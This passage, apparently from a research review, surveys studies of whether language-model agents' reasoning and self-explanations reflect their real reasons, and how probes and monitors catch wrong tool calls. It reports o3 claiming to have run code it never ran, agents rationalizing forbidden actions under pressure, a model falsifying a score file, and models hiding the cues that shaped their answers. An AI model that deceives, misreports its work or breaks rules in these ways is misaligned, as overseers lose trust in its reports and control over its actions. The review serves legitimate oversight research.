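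When answers flipped, the reasoning sometimes contained a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. For example, one model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand and then rejected the statement that they are the cheapest.

Such breaks suggest that a model can reach its answer without following its written argument. They also occur without steering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates a side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change.

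But Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, so the vector may have changed the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Many of the flipped responses were also incoherent. In a random sample of 200 that GPT-5-mini had classified, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

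Steering hardly changed any answers from GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. This was true even for anachronisms, where the probe still did well. Cox and colleagues speculate that such models rely more on what they write. But steering did change the tool calls of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models, so the difference may come from the task or the particular model.

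### Easy questions and hard ones

The clearest evidence on difficulty comes from much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, with GPQA-Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions. Both use four answer options, so a probe gains little from recognising the topic.

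The researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer at points throughout its reasoning. They used a probe that combines the hidden states of many tokens, since ordinary linear probes did little better than chance. They also stopped the model and forced it to answer. Finally, they showed the reasoning so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named an answer only if the text had indicated one.

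The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. They measured this by comparing how quickly the probe and the outside reader improved as the reasoning went on:

performativity = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

A score near zero means the answer appears in the text about as fast as it forms in the hidden states. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so it had a sizeable gap even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

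In one question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted an answer with over 90 per cent confidence from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another question, about Python 3, the model first favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 its text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer.

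Phrases that signal a change of mind also seem to reflect internal uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0 per cent of steps when the probe stayed above 90 per cent confidence throughout the response, compared with 4.5 per cent in other responses. The researchers found no consistent order between these phrases and shifts in the probe's output, so a particular "wait" may come before or after the internal change.

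Performative reasoning does little for most questions, but it may correct a few answers. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95 per cent confidence cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when their initial belief was strong.

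Model size also matters. On MMLU-Redux, the final answer was easier to predict at the start of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained to imitate it. A larger agent may therefore decide on a given tool call earlier than the small models in the steering experiment, although a harder task could offset this.

### An assistant that decides while it writes

The most thorough study of a decision to act is by Mendi and Bent, whose assistant either speaks or stays silent in a group conversation. It should speak at about 13 per cent of the moments in their dataset, for one of five reasons, such as to correct a factual error or supply data. Using probes, they could clearly read Qwen3-8B's choice only in the last quarter of its reasoning. On full conversations, they found a modest early signal beyond the text, but it was much weaker than the one after reasoning.

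With reasoning, the model spoke at 23.2 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9 per cent without it. But it also became too cautious, and the share of useful moments it missed rose from 2.6 to 57.9 per cent.

This large change could come from the model entering a reasoning mode, whatever it then writes. To isolate the content, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7 per cent of decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. The difference gives

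content effect = 40.3 − 27.7 = 12.6 percentage points

The first half of the reasoning therefore preserves some decisions that would change if filler replaced it. Mendi and Bent call the effect modest. It may understate the influence of the full reasoning, because the decision becomes readable only after the point where they cut the text.

They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in one version with a bonus for decisions that depend on the reasoning:

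reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "dep" is 1 if the decision differs between full and truncated reasoning. In three training runs, the content effect was 6.3 to 11.0 points, no higher than before training. The bonus may have failed because it also rewards dependence on the presence of text, regardless of its content.

The stated reasons became more accurate. GPT-5 sorted each piece of reasoning into one of the five types, and Mendi and Bent compared the result with the correct reason for that conversation. Agreement rose from 0.378 in the original model to 0.425 after training for accuracy alone and 0.474 after training with the bonus. These differences are uncertain, since two people who labelled 120 examples chose the same type for only 38.3 per cent of them.

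A more accurate reason describes the conversation better, but the model may have acted on something else. To look for the reason inside the original model, Mendi and Bent trained a probe on cases where the stated and correct reasons matched, then tested it on 89 where they differed. Before the model began its reasoning, the probe's prediction matched the stated reason in 25.8 per cent of cases and the correct one in 34.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end of the reasoning, it matched the stated reason in 40.4 per cent and the correct one in 20.2 per cent.

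Mendi and Bent take this as a sign that the model builds its explanation while it reasons, rather than reading it from an existing internal state. But by the end of its reasoning, the model has already written the explanation, so the probe may only be detecting that text. The version trained for accuracy also doesn't fit the pattern very well. Before that version reasoned, the probe already matched its stated reason in 51.2 per cent of cases and the correct one in 20.2 per cent. With 84 cases, that gap fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.072), so it remains possible that this version had an early form of its explanation before it reasoned.

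### When the reasoning has to do the work

Reasoning also changes ordinary tool decisions. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) turned reasoning on under three styles of prompt. With all three, unneeded calls almost disappeared and missed calls increased, the same shift towards caution as in the group conversations. Without a filler control, we can't tell whether the content of the reasoning or the change of mode caused the shift.

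The strongest evidence that reasoning decides the outcome comes from tasks the model can't finish while it reads the prompt. In the arithmetic problems, the two-step result became reliably readable only in the written working. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged in its hidden states and its text at nearly the same rate. Okcu and colleagues' grid-navigating agent kept changing its preferred move well into its reasoning. Reasoning that only justified an earlier choice would not produce these patterns.

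Many requests in When2Call and BFCL are relatively easy because the model has to compare one request with a short list of tools, which it can often do before it writes. In a longer task, the model may not be able to tell whether it needs a tool until it has done some of the work. Suppose a user asks whether a trip fits a budget, and the agent has to add up six known costs before it can tell whether it needs to look up a seventh. A probe at the end of the prompt should be poor at predicting that call. If researchers changed one of the written sums so that the total already exceeded the budget, an agent that relies on its reasoning should skip the call.

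## When asked afterwards, does the agent report its real reasons?

An agent can usually give a sensible reason for an earlier tool call, but it is unclear whether that reason describes what produced the call. In related tests, models have left out known causes of their behaviour, described methods they did not use, and claimed to have used tools they did not have. A model's answer about its earlier behaviour can also depend on its earlier internal states, but the evidence for this comes from tests on single words and learned preferences, and the model's access to those states is unreliable.

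### What the model has to go on

When a user asks the Oslo agent why it looked up the weather, the model can draw on the transcript and on what it learned in training, including that assistants look up the weather because they lack live data. Another model could give the same explanation from the same two sources.

Only the model's own earlier states could tell it more. For each token, every layer computes two vectors from the hidden state, a key k and a value v. When the model later writes its explanation, each attention head compares a query vector q for the current token with the earlier keys and takes a weighted average of the earlier values:

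output = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, where w = softmax(q · k / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The values come from hidden states, so they can carry information that isn't in the text, such as the signal probes detect at the end of the prompt when a tool call is coming.

Each layer can read only what the same layer computed for earlier tokens, so only the few remaining layers can use a signal that forms in a late layer. In Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector was fully effective only from layer 24, which leaves at most 12 layers to read the signal and turn it into words.

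The program may discard the stored keys and values when a turn ends, but it can recompute them as long as the text stays the same. However, if the call depended on chance in sampling, the model can't determine from the text or the keys and values why it made the call in this run and not in another.

### When the earlier reasoning is gone

Some systems delete the reasoning from earlier turns before the model reads the conversation again. The model then recomputes its states from a text in which the call directly follows the request. It loses the wording of the reasoning and any information from it that the earlier states held at the call's tokens. Suppose someone asks the agent that added up six costs before looking up a seventh why it did the lookup. If the sums have been deleted, the agent can redo them and may arrive at the right reason, but it is reconstructing that reason.

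In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research lab Transluce found that the OpenAI model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the result into its answer. When challenged, it often defended such claims with more invented detail. Transluce suggested that one cause was the deletion of the model's reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had obtained a number, the model no longer had that information.

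Missing information doesn't explain why the model invented an answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A model trained with tools but tested without them may describe what it would normally do. False claims of tool use are easy to check because the program's log records real tool calls, but it doesn't record the reasons for them.

### The wrong method, described correctly

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

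That correctly describes how people learn to add at school, and the model could have taken it from a textbook. It does not match the computation the researchers traced, although their tracing method relies on an approximation of the model.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that we should expect such errors because a model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other answer, without separate information about how that process works. The paper also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice. Anyone testing explanations should therefore collect several for each action.

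### Causes that go unmentioned

In hint experiments, researchers plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used several cues, such as arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by up to 36 points across 13 tasks, but the models almost never mentioned the cues in their explanations.

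Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

Both studies score reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, so they measure what it discloses without being asked. A direct question afterwards might bring out more. Planted hints are also a narrow test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method for more faithful explanations that gained 35 points in the hint setting but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

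Karvonen and colleagues look for causes that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, Gemma 3 27B gave 2 to 9 as the range of values returned by a function called with 10 and 2, when the true range was 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one response.

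In another case, which the researchers chose by hand, a model invented a file name for a tool call. They traced this to a rule in the system prompt that told the model to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The call itself contains no sign of the rule. A model asked about the file name could easily give a more obvious reason, such as that files of this kind usually have such names.

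### Explanations under pressure

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026), agents receive tasks they can complete only by breaking a rule. One agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight. It searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. It then wrote that, given the urgency, it had to book a flight "as an exception".

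GPT-4o read the agents' reasoning and scored it from 0 to 5 for rationalization. A high score meant the agent acknowledged the rule and argued for overriding it. The table shows the results for agents without special safeguards. Rule adherence is the average share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied. Success includes a justified refusal when the task was impossible.

| Model | Rule adherence, low to high pressure | Success, low to high pressure | Rationalization score |
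| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 0.131 to 0.092 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 0.122 to 0.116 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 0.481 to 0.500 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 0.663 to 0.585 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 0.609 to 0.690 | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that more capable models use their reasoning to construct justifications. That may be right, but an objectionable justification can still be a faithful explanation. In the Tokyo case, the agent gave urgency as its reason for breaking the rule. It refused to break the rule when it faced the same deadlock without the signs of urgency, so urgency did affect its decision.

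The scores may also be biased. GPT-4o was the judge and gave itself the highest score, and Jiang and Tang acknowledge that a judge may respond differently to reasoning that resembles its own. The agents wrote this reasoning while they were acting, so the study doesn't show what reasons they would have given afterwards.

### Reports that follow a tool's description

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) required four commercial models to include with every tool call a short description of their state and a rating from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In all 200 runs, the models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time.

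Some agents also had a tool that supposedly cleared "internal buffers" and reset the model to a baseline, but it only returned a message saying it had done so. After the models used it, their distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, which had initially reported little distress, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". A neutral tool that checked the system's status left Opus's rating unchanged and lowered GPT-5.1's by only 0.08.

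The tool's description accounted for most of the effect. When the description was soothing and the reply was neutral, ratings fell by 1.29 points. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to report only on task progress and to treat soothing language as cosmetic.

These reports describe a state, not a reason for acting. Szeider acknowledges that they could be accurate if the description changes something inside the model and the report reflects that change. Either way, someone reading "cautiously optimistic" in an agent's log would be wrong to infer that the task was going better.

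### "Did you mean to say that?"

The best evidence that a model can consult its earlier states comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025). Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

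He then repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's hidden states while it read the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant the word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching vector reduced disavowals more than adding a control vector for some other word. Adding the matching vector only after the reply did not have a similar effect.

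The text was the same with and without the vector, so the difference in the model's answers came from what its states contained before the word appeared. But when the model accepted the word, it invented a reason for having thought of bread. An agent might similarly be able to tell that it intended a tool call but still make up the reason.

The model may simply compare the word in the transcript with the word its earlier states had predicted, and disown the transcript's word if the two don't match. Lindsey says that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrowly specialised, and that injected vectors put a model in an unnatural situation.

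In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

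To check whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The ability nearly disappeared when he did not explain the experiment. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

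### Which states a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for the part of a model's internal state that it can report. Their method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how a small change to the hidden state h at one layer affects the final hidden state at that token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

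J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the weights of the output head gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the hidden state along the vector for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word at some point. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states they can build from a few of these vectors.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The vector for "soccer" was strongly active just before the answer, and when they swapped it for the "rugby" vector, the model answered "rugby". They then split an ordinary concept vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swap with each part at the same strength.

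| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers |
| --- | --- |
| Single-word J-space vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance lay inside the J-space, so most of what the model represents about a concept seems to have little direct effect on its reports. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on what the model says.

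A different experiment is less open to this objection. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model produced an adjective ("unacceptable"), but the word "adjective" did not appear in their readings of the J-space. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" did appear. The model used the same property in both cases but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it.

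In this experiment, the question came before the passage. But a user asks about a tool call after the model has processed the prompt, so the question can't change the states the model computed then. If some feature of the request influenced the call without entering the J-space, the model may be unable to retrieve it and may have to infer it from the text.

Li (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, also found that models can report only some of their internal activity. The prompt contained sentences labelled according to how far each one moved the model's hidden state along a chosen direction. Models learned from these examples to report the labels and to shift their states along the direction, but only for a limited set of directions. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), success depended on the number of examples, how much of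 the variation in the model's states the direction captured, and whether the direction was interpretable.

Lindsey objects that a model could learn the labels from the meaning of the sentences without using its internal states. The tool-call vector would be worth testing this way, with requests matched for wording. Even simple facts about its own processing can be hard for a model to report. For example, the same survey cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1 can't tell how long its own reasoning is.

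### Reporting learned preferences

A model can also know something general about how it decides, without remembering any particular decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary customers. One of them, Macbeth, was always shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the customer preferred the option with the higher score:

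score = Σ ωᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of an attribute and ωᵢ is its weight, which the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100. They showed the models 50 choices per customer but never the weights. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense to guess the weights.

The researchers used 50 new choices per customer to estimate the weights the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and those estimated from their choices.

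| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used half of the customers, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

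The models never made a choice and reported a weight in the same conversation, so these reports can't come from the transcript. They might not come from introspection either. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose low ceilings may also train it to say that it prefers them.

For tool use, the comparable claim would be "I tend to use the calculator for long multiplications". An agent could learn to make such statements accurately and still be wrong about why it made a particular call.

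### From states to causes

Even full access to a model's internal states might not reveal why it acted. Karvonen and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a behaviour. Opus read the transcript and could also use one of three tools that translate hidden states into words or labelled features. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

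None of the tools improved its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. Better tools might do more, and the researchers excluded any that intervene on the model. In the Oslo case, these results suggest that a readout might contain "weather", "live data" and "tool" without showing which of them led to the call.

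Training on the results of such experiments looks more promising. The researchers showed models their own transcripts and asked questions such as whether the model's description of the function would change if someone renamed the function's parameters. Training the models on the measured answers improved their predictions on new cases, on prompts from another source and in the hint setting. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. An agent may therefore be able to learn to say whether it would still have called the tool with a different prompt, even if its explanation of why it called the tool remains unreliable.

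### An experiment on tool calls

As of October 2026, no known study compares a probe's reading with the agent's later explanation of the same tool call. Tatsat and Shater compared their probes with logged behaviour, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* compared its probes with the results of taking the tools away. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 falsifying a score file while its J-space contained the word "manipulation". That example compares an internal signal with an action, and it would have been useful to ask the model afterwards why it had edited the file.

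The missing experiment could combine Lindsey's test with the tool-call vector. Experimenters would give Qwen3-8B requests that it normally answers in text, such as "Explore the function body in solve.py", write a tool call into its response, and then ask whether it meant to make that call. They would do this with and without the vector, keeping the text the same so that only the hidden states differ.

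| Change to the hidden states | Expected answer if the model consults its earlier states |
| --- | --- |
| None | The call was an accident |
| Tool-call vector added at the end of the prompt | The call was intended |
| Random vector of the same length added there | The call was an accident |
| Tool-call vector added only during the later question | The call was an accident |

The program must keep the altered keys and values until the model answers, because recomputing them from the text removes the vector's effect. Running the experiment both ways would provide another control.

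A model that passes this test has some access to whether it intended the call. To test whether it reports its real reasons, researchers need calls with a known cause. They could use CHIVE's method to find edits that sharply change how often the agent calls the tool, then ask the agent why it made the call, several times each with and without its earlier reasoning. An observer could use each explanation to predict the effects of the edits, and researchers could score the explanations using Mayne and colleagues' method.

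A second model should explain the same calls from the transcript alone. If its explanations are just as useful to the observer, the agent's own explanations provide no evidence that it has special access to its reasons. The second model should be closely similar to the agent, because similar models predict each other well, according to work that Lindsey cites.

Probes would help to check what the agent says about when it decided to call a tool and whether it needed to. Suppose it says it planned to answer from memory until, halfway through its reasoning, it noticed that the price might have changed. If a probe had predicted the call with near certainty at the end of the prompt, and the agent also made the call whenever researchers forced it to choose at that point, it probably didn't change its mind halfway through. If it says it used the calculator because it couldn't do the multiplication,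 researchers can compare this with the need probe's score, then run the problem ten times without the calculator to see how often the agent gets it right.

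## Can a wrong call be caught before it runs?

Monitors can catch many wrong tool calls before they run, but they usually raise many false alarms in doing so. A monitor can raise a warning at the end of the prompt, or it can wait until the model has written the call and use the tool's name and arguments as well. Waiting does little harm, because the program has not yet executed the call.

### A request that falls between two tools

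*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* turns the tool vectors from its steering experiments into an early warning. The researchers measure the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the prompt and each tool vector, then subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest:

gap = s₁ − s₂

If a request scores 0.91 for the calendar tool and 0.90 for the notes tool, the scores are so close that the model could easily choose the wrong one. A mix-up is less likely with scores of 0.91 and 0.70.

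The table shows the AUROC of the gap for ranking wrong calls above correct ones on BFCL. The other signals in the table come from the model's output probabilities. The first-token margin compares the probabilities of the first tokens of the two most likely tool names, and the full-name margin compares the probabilities of the whole names.

| Model | Wrong calls | Gap | First-token margin | Full-name margin |
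| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap clearly beat the first-token margin on every model except Qwen 3 4B. It did about as well as the full-name margin, and chance could explain all the differences between them. So the hidden state doesn't seem to add much to what the output probabilities show, but it is much faster to use. Scoring every full name added 138 to 446 milliseconds per request, while the gap added less than a tenth of a millisecond.

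The researchers also calculated the effect of holding back the 30 per cent of calls with the smallest gaps. For Gemma 3 4B, this would have stopped 15 of the 20 wrong calls, along with more than 130 correct ones. For Qwen 3 4B, it would have stopped only 43 per cent of the wrong calls, not much better than holding back calls at random.

A small gap is a reason to check a call, but the tool with the closest vector is not a reliable replacement for the model's choice. When the researchers used that tool instead on 20 airline tasks, the change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across five models. None of these changes was statistically significant with so few tasks.

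### Reading the finished call

The gap concerns only the choice of tool, so it can't reveal a wrong argument, such as the wrong city in a weather request. To catch such errors, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* trained linear probes on the hidden state at the finished call's last token to predict whether BFCL's checker would reject the call. The study dropped four of its 18 models because they made too many errors. For most of the remaining models, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.80 in most layers. Probes on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models of about 8 billion, and the middle to late layers worked best.

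Some of this success may come from recognising the programming language. Each model received 600 tasks with Python tools and 150 with Java or JavaScript tools, and the models made far more mistakes on the 150. The published accuracies imply that Qwen3-8B made 59 of its 84 errors there, but only 91 of its 666 correct calls. For a rule that flags every Java or JavaScript call,

AUROC = (1 + share of wrong calls flagged − share of correct calls flagged) / 2 = (1 + 0.70 − 0.14) / 2 = 0.78

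This rule uses no information about whether a particular call is right, yet its score is close to the 0.80 that most probes exceeded. The paper doesn't score its probes within a single language, which would show how much they add to the rule.

The researchers also trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others. For example, they trained on wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax, then tested on unneeded calls, invented names and arguments of the wrong type. Probes for many of the models still scored above 0.75. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect incorrectness in general. However, a probe that detected Java code instead of errors could also score well if both groups of errors are common in Java.

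A program can catch some of these errors without a probe by checking the call against the tool's description. This check finds invented names, missing arguments and values of the wrong type. It can't detect a wrong value of the right type, such as Bergen instead of Oslo. Errors of this kind made up about half of Qwen3-8B's total. A probe would be most useful for catching them, so it would help to know the probe's score on these errors alone.

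### Running the model again

One way to check a call is to ask the model for it several times and see whether the answers agree, which requires no access to hidden states. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, compared this method with a small neural network that reads the model's last-layer hidden states at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. The tasks involved calculators and tools for finance, health, sustainability and shopping. They labelled a call as wrong if its name or arguments differed from the dataset's reference call, so an equally good alternative could count as an error.

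| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned | Wrong calls caught by the probe | Wrong calls caught by three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

Healy and colleagues' probe catches a larger share of wrong calls than repeated runs only for Qwen, though they write that it catches more errors than the sampling methods on every model. Their comparison table gives the probe a recall of 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B, but that figure averages over correct and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the recall is 0.53. Repeated runs raised almost no false alarms, while about two-thirds of the probe's alarms for Qwen were false. The comparison is rough because, judging from the published figures, the two methods were tested on different proportions of wrong calls for Llama and Qwen.

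The probe's advantage is speed, since it uses states that the model computes anyway. The team left tests on new tools to future work.

### False alarms when errors are rare

The share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes. If p is the share of calls that are wrong, r the share of wrong calls that the probe catches, and f the share of correct calls that it flags, then

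genuine alarms = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

When set to catch 90 per cent of wrong calls, the probes in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* also flagged an average of about 34 per cent of correct calls for the 70-billion-parameter models, and 50 to 60 per cent for the smaller models.

Suppose an agent built on one of the larger models makes 1,000 calls, of which 10 are wrong. The probe catches nine of them but also flags about 337 of the 990 correct calls, so only 2.6 per cent of its alarms are genuine. If 100 of the calls were wrong, as is typical of these models on BFCL, 23 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be genuine.

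A person who had to review every alarm would soon stop paying attention. An alarm could instead trigger an automatic check that takes more computation than the probe, such as running the model three times. In the example, that check would cover 346 calls instead of all 1,000, but it would not catch the one wrong call that the probe missed.

### An overwrite that the reasoning doesn't mention

Many agents write reasoning before they act, so a monitor could read that reasoning instead of the hidden states. Sarfati compared the two in *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, a report for Goodfire, an interpretability company. The 320-billion-parameter model worked on software bugs from real projects and could act only by writing shell commands. A command counted as an overwrite if it changed or deleted a file that had existed when the agent started.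 Sarfati labeled each command by comparing the files before and after it ran.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent also had a separate tool for editing files, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.981. But a rule based only on which tool the agent was about to use reached 0.959, because the agent made nearly all overwrites with the editing tool. Sarfati therefore removed that tool and paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, such as another Python script, from a similar point in a different run.

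The new probe read the token that opens the tool call, before the model had written any of the command. It was trained on eight software projects and scored 0.986 on 350 commands from four others. This is good evidence that it works on unfamiliar code, at least for this model.

The model wrote no reasoning for more than half of those commands, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have had nothing to assess. The probe still scored 0.978 on the commands without reasoning, and it scored 0.994 on the 156 with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged from the reasoning how likely an overwrite was, scored 0.893, as did a classifier that counted words. When each method's threshold was set to flag about 1 per cent of harmless commands, the probe caught 96.9 per cent of overwrites and Claude caught 9.4 per cent.

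The comparison overstates how much the hidden states add to the text. Claude saw only a short description of the setting and the latest piece of reasoning, while the probe's input reflected the whole conversation. In one case, a script had failed because it ran in the wrong directory, and the model's reasoning ended with "Rerun without that." Claude put the chance of an overwrite at 20 per cent. The failed script was meant to edit three files, so a judge that had seen it could easily have predicted the overwrite. A fairer test would give the judge the full conversation.

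A monitor could also wait for the finished command. A simple classifier that read these commands scored 0.966, and a write-protected copy of the files would block overwrites without predicting anything. Sarfati recommends using such a block alongside the probe. The probe mainly missed indirect overwrites, such as a test run that also set aside the agent's changes to the code. Its false alarms were mostly attempted edits that failed, so the probe seems to detect the action the model is attempting rather than its effect on the files.

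Sarfati set the threshold so that the probe would catch 90 per cent of the overwrites in the training projects. In the test projects, it caught 94 per cent of overwrites and flagged 3 per cent of the matched harmless commands. About 7 per cent of all commands were overwrites, so roughly 70 per cent of alarms would be genuine. If only one command in a thousand were an overwrite, about 3 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

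None of these overwrites was a wrong call, because the agent had been asked to fix the bugs. In other runs, the instructions forbade any change to existing files, and the model never broke that rule in 2,110 commands. The probe was tested on 600 of those commands and flagged 10, all false alarms. It is still unknown whether the probe would catch a forbidden overwrite.

### When the written reasoning becomes less useful

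In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Monitorability here means how well another model can work out what an agent did, or what influenced it, from the text it produced. *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced the measure:

monitorability = share of positive cases detected × share of negative cases cleared

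A monitor that detects 80 per cent of cases and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.72, and a random one scores 0.25. In that study, monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

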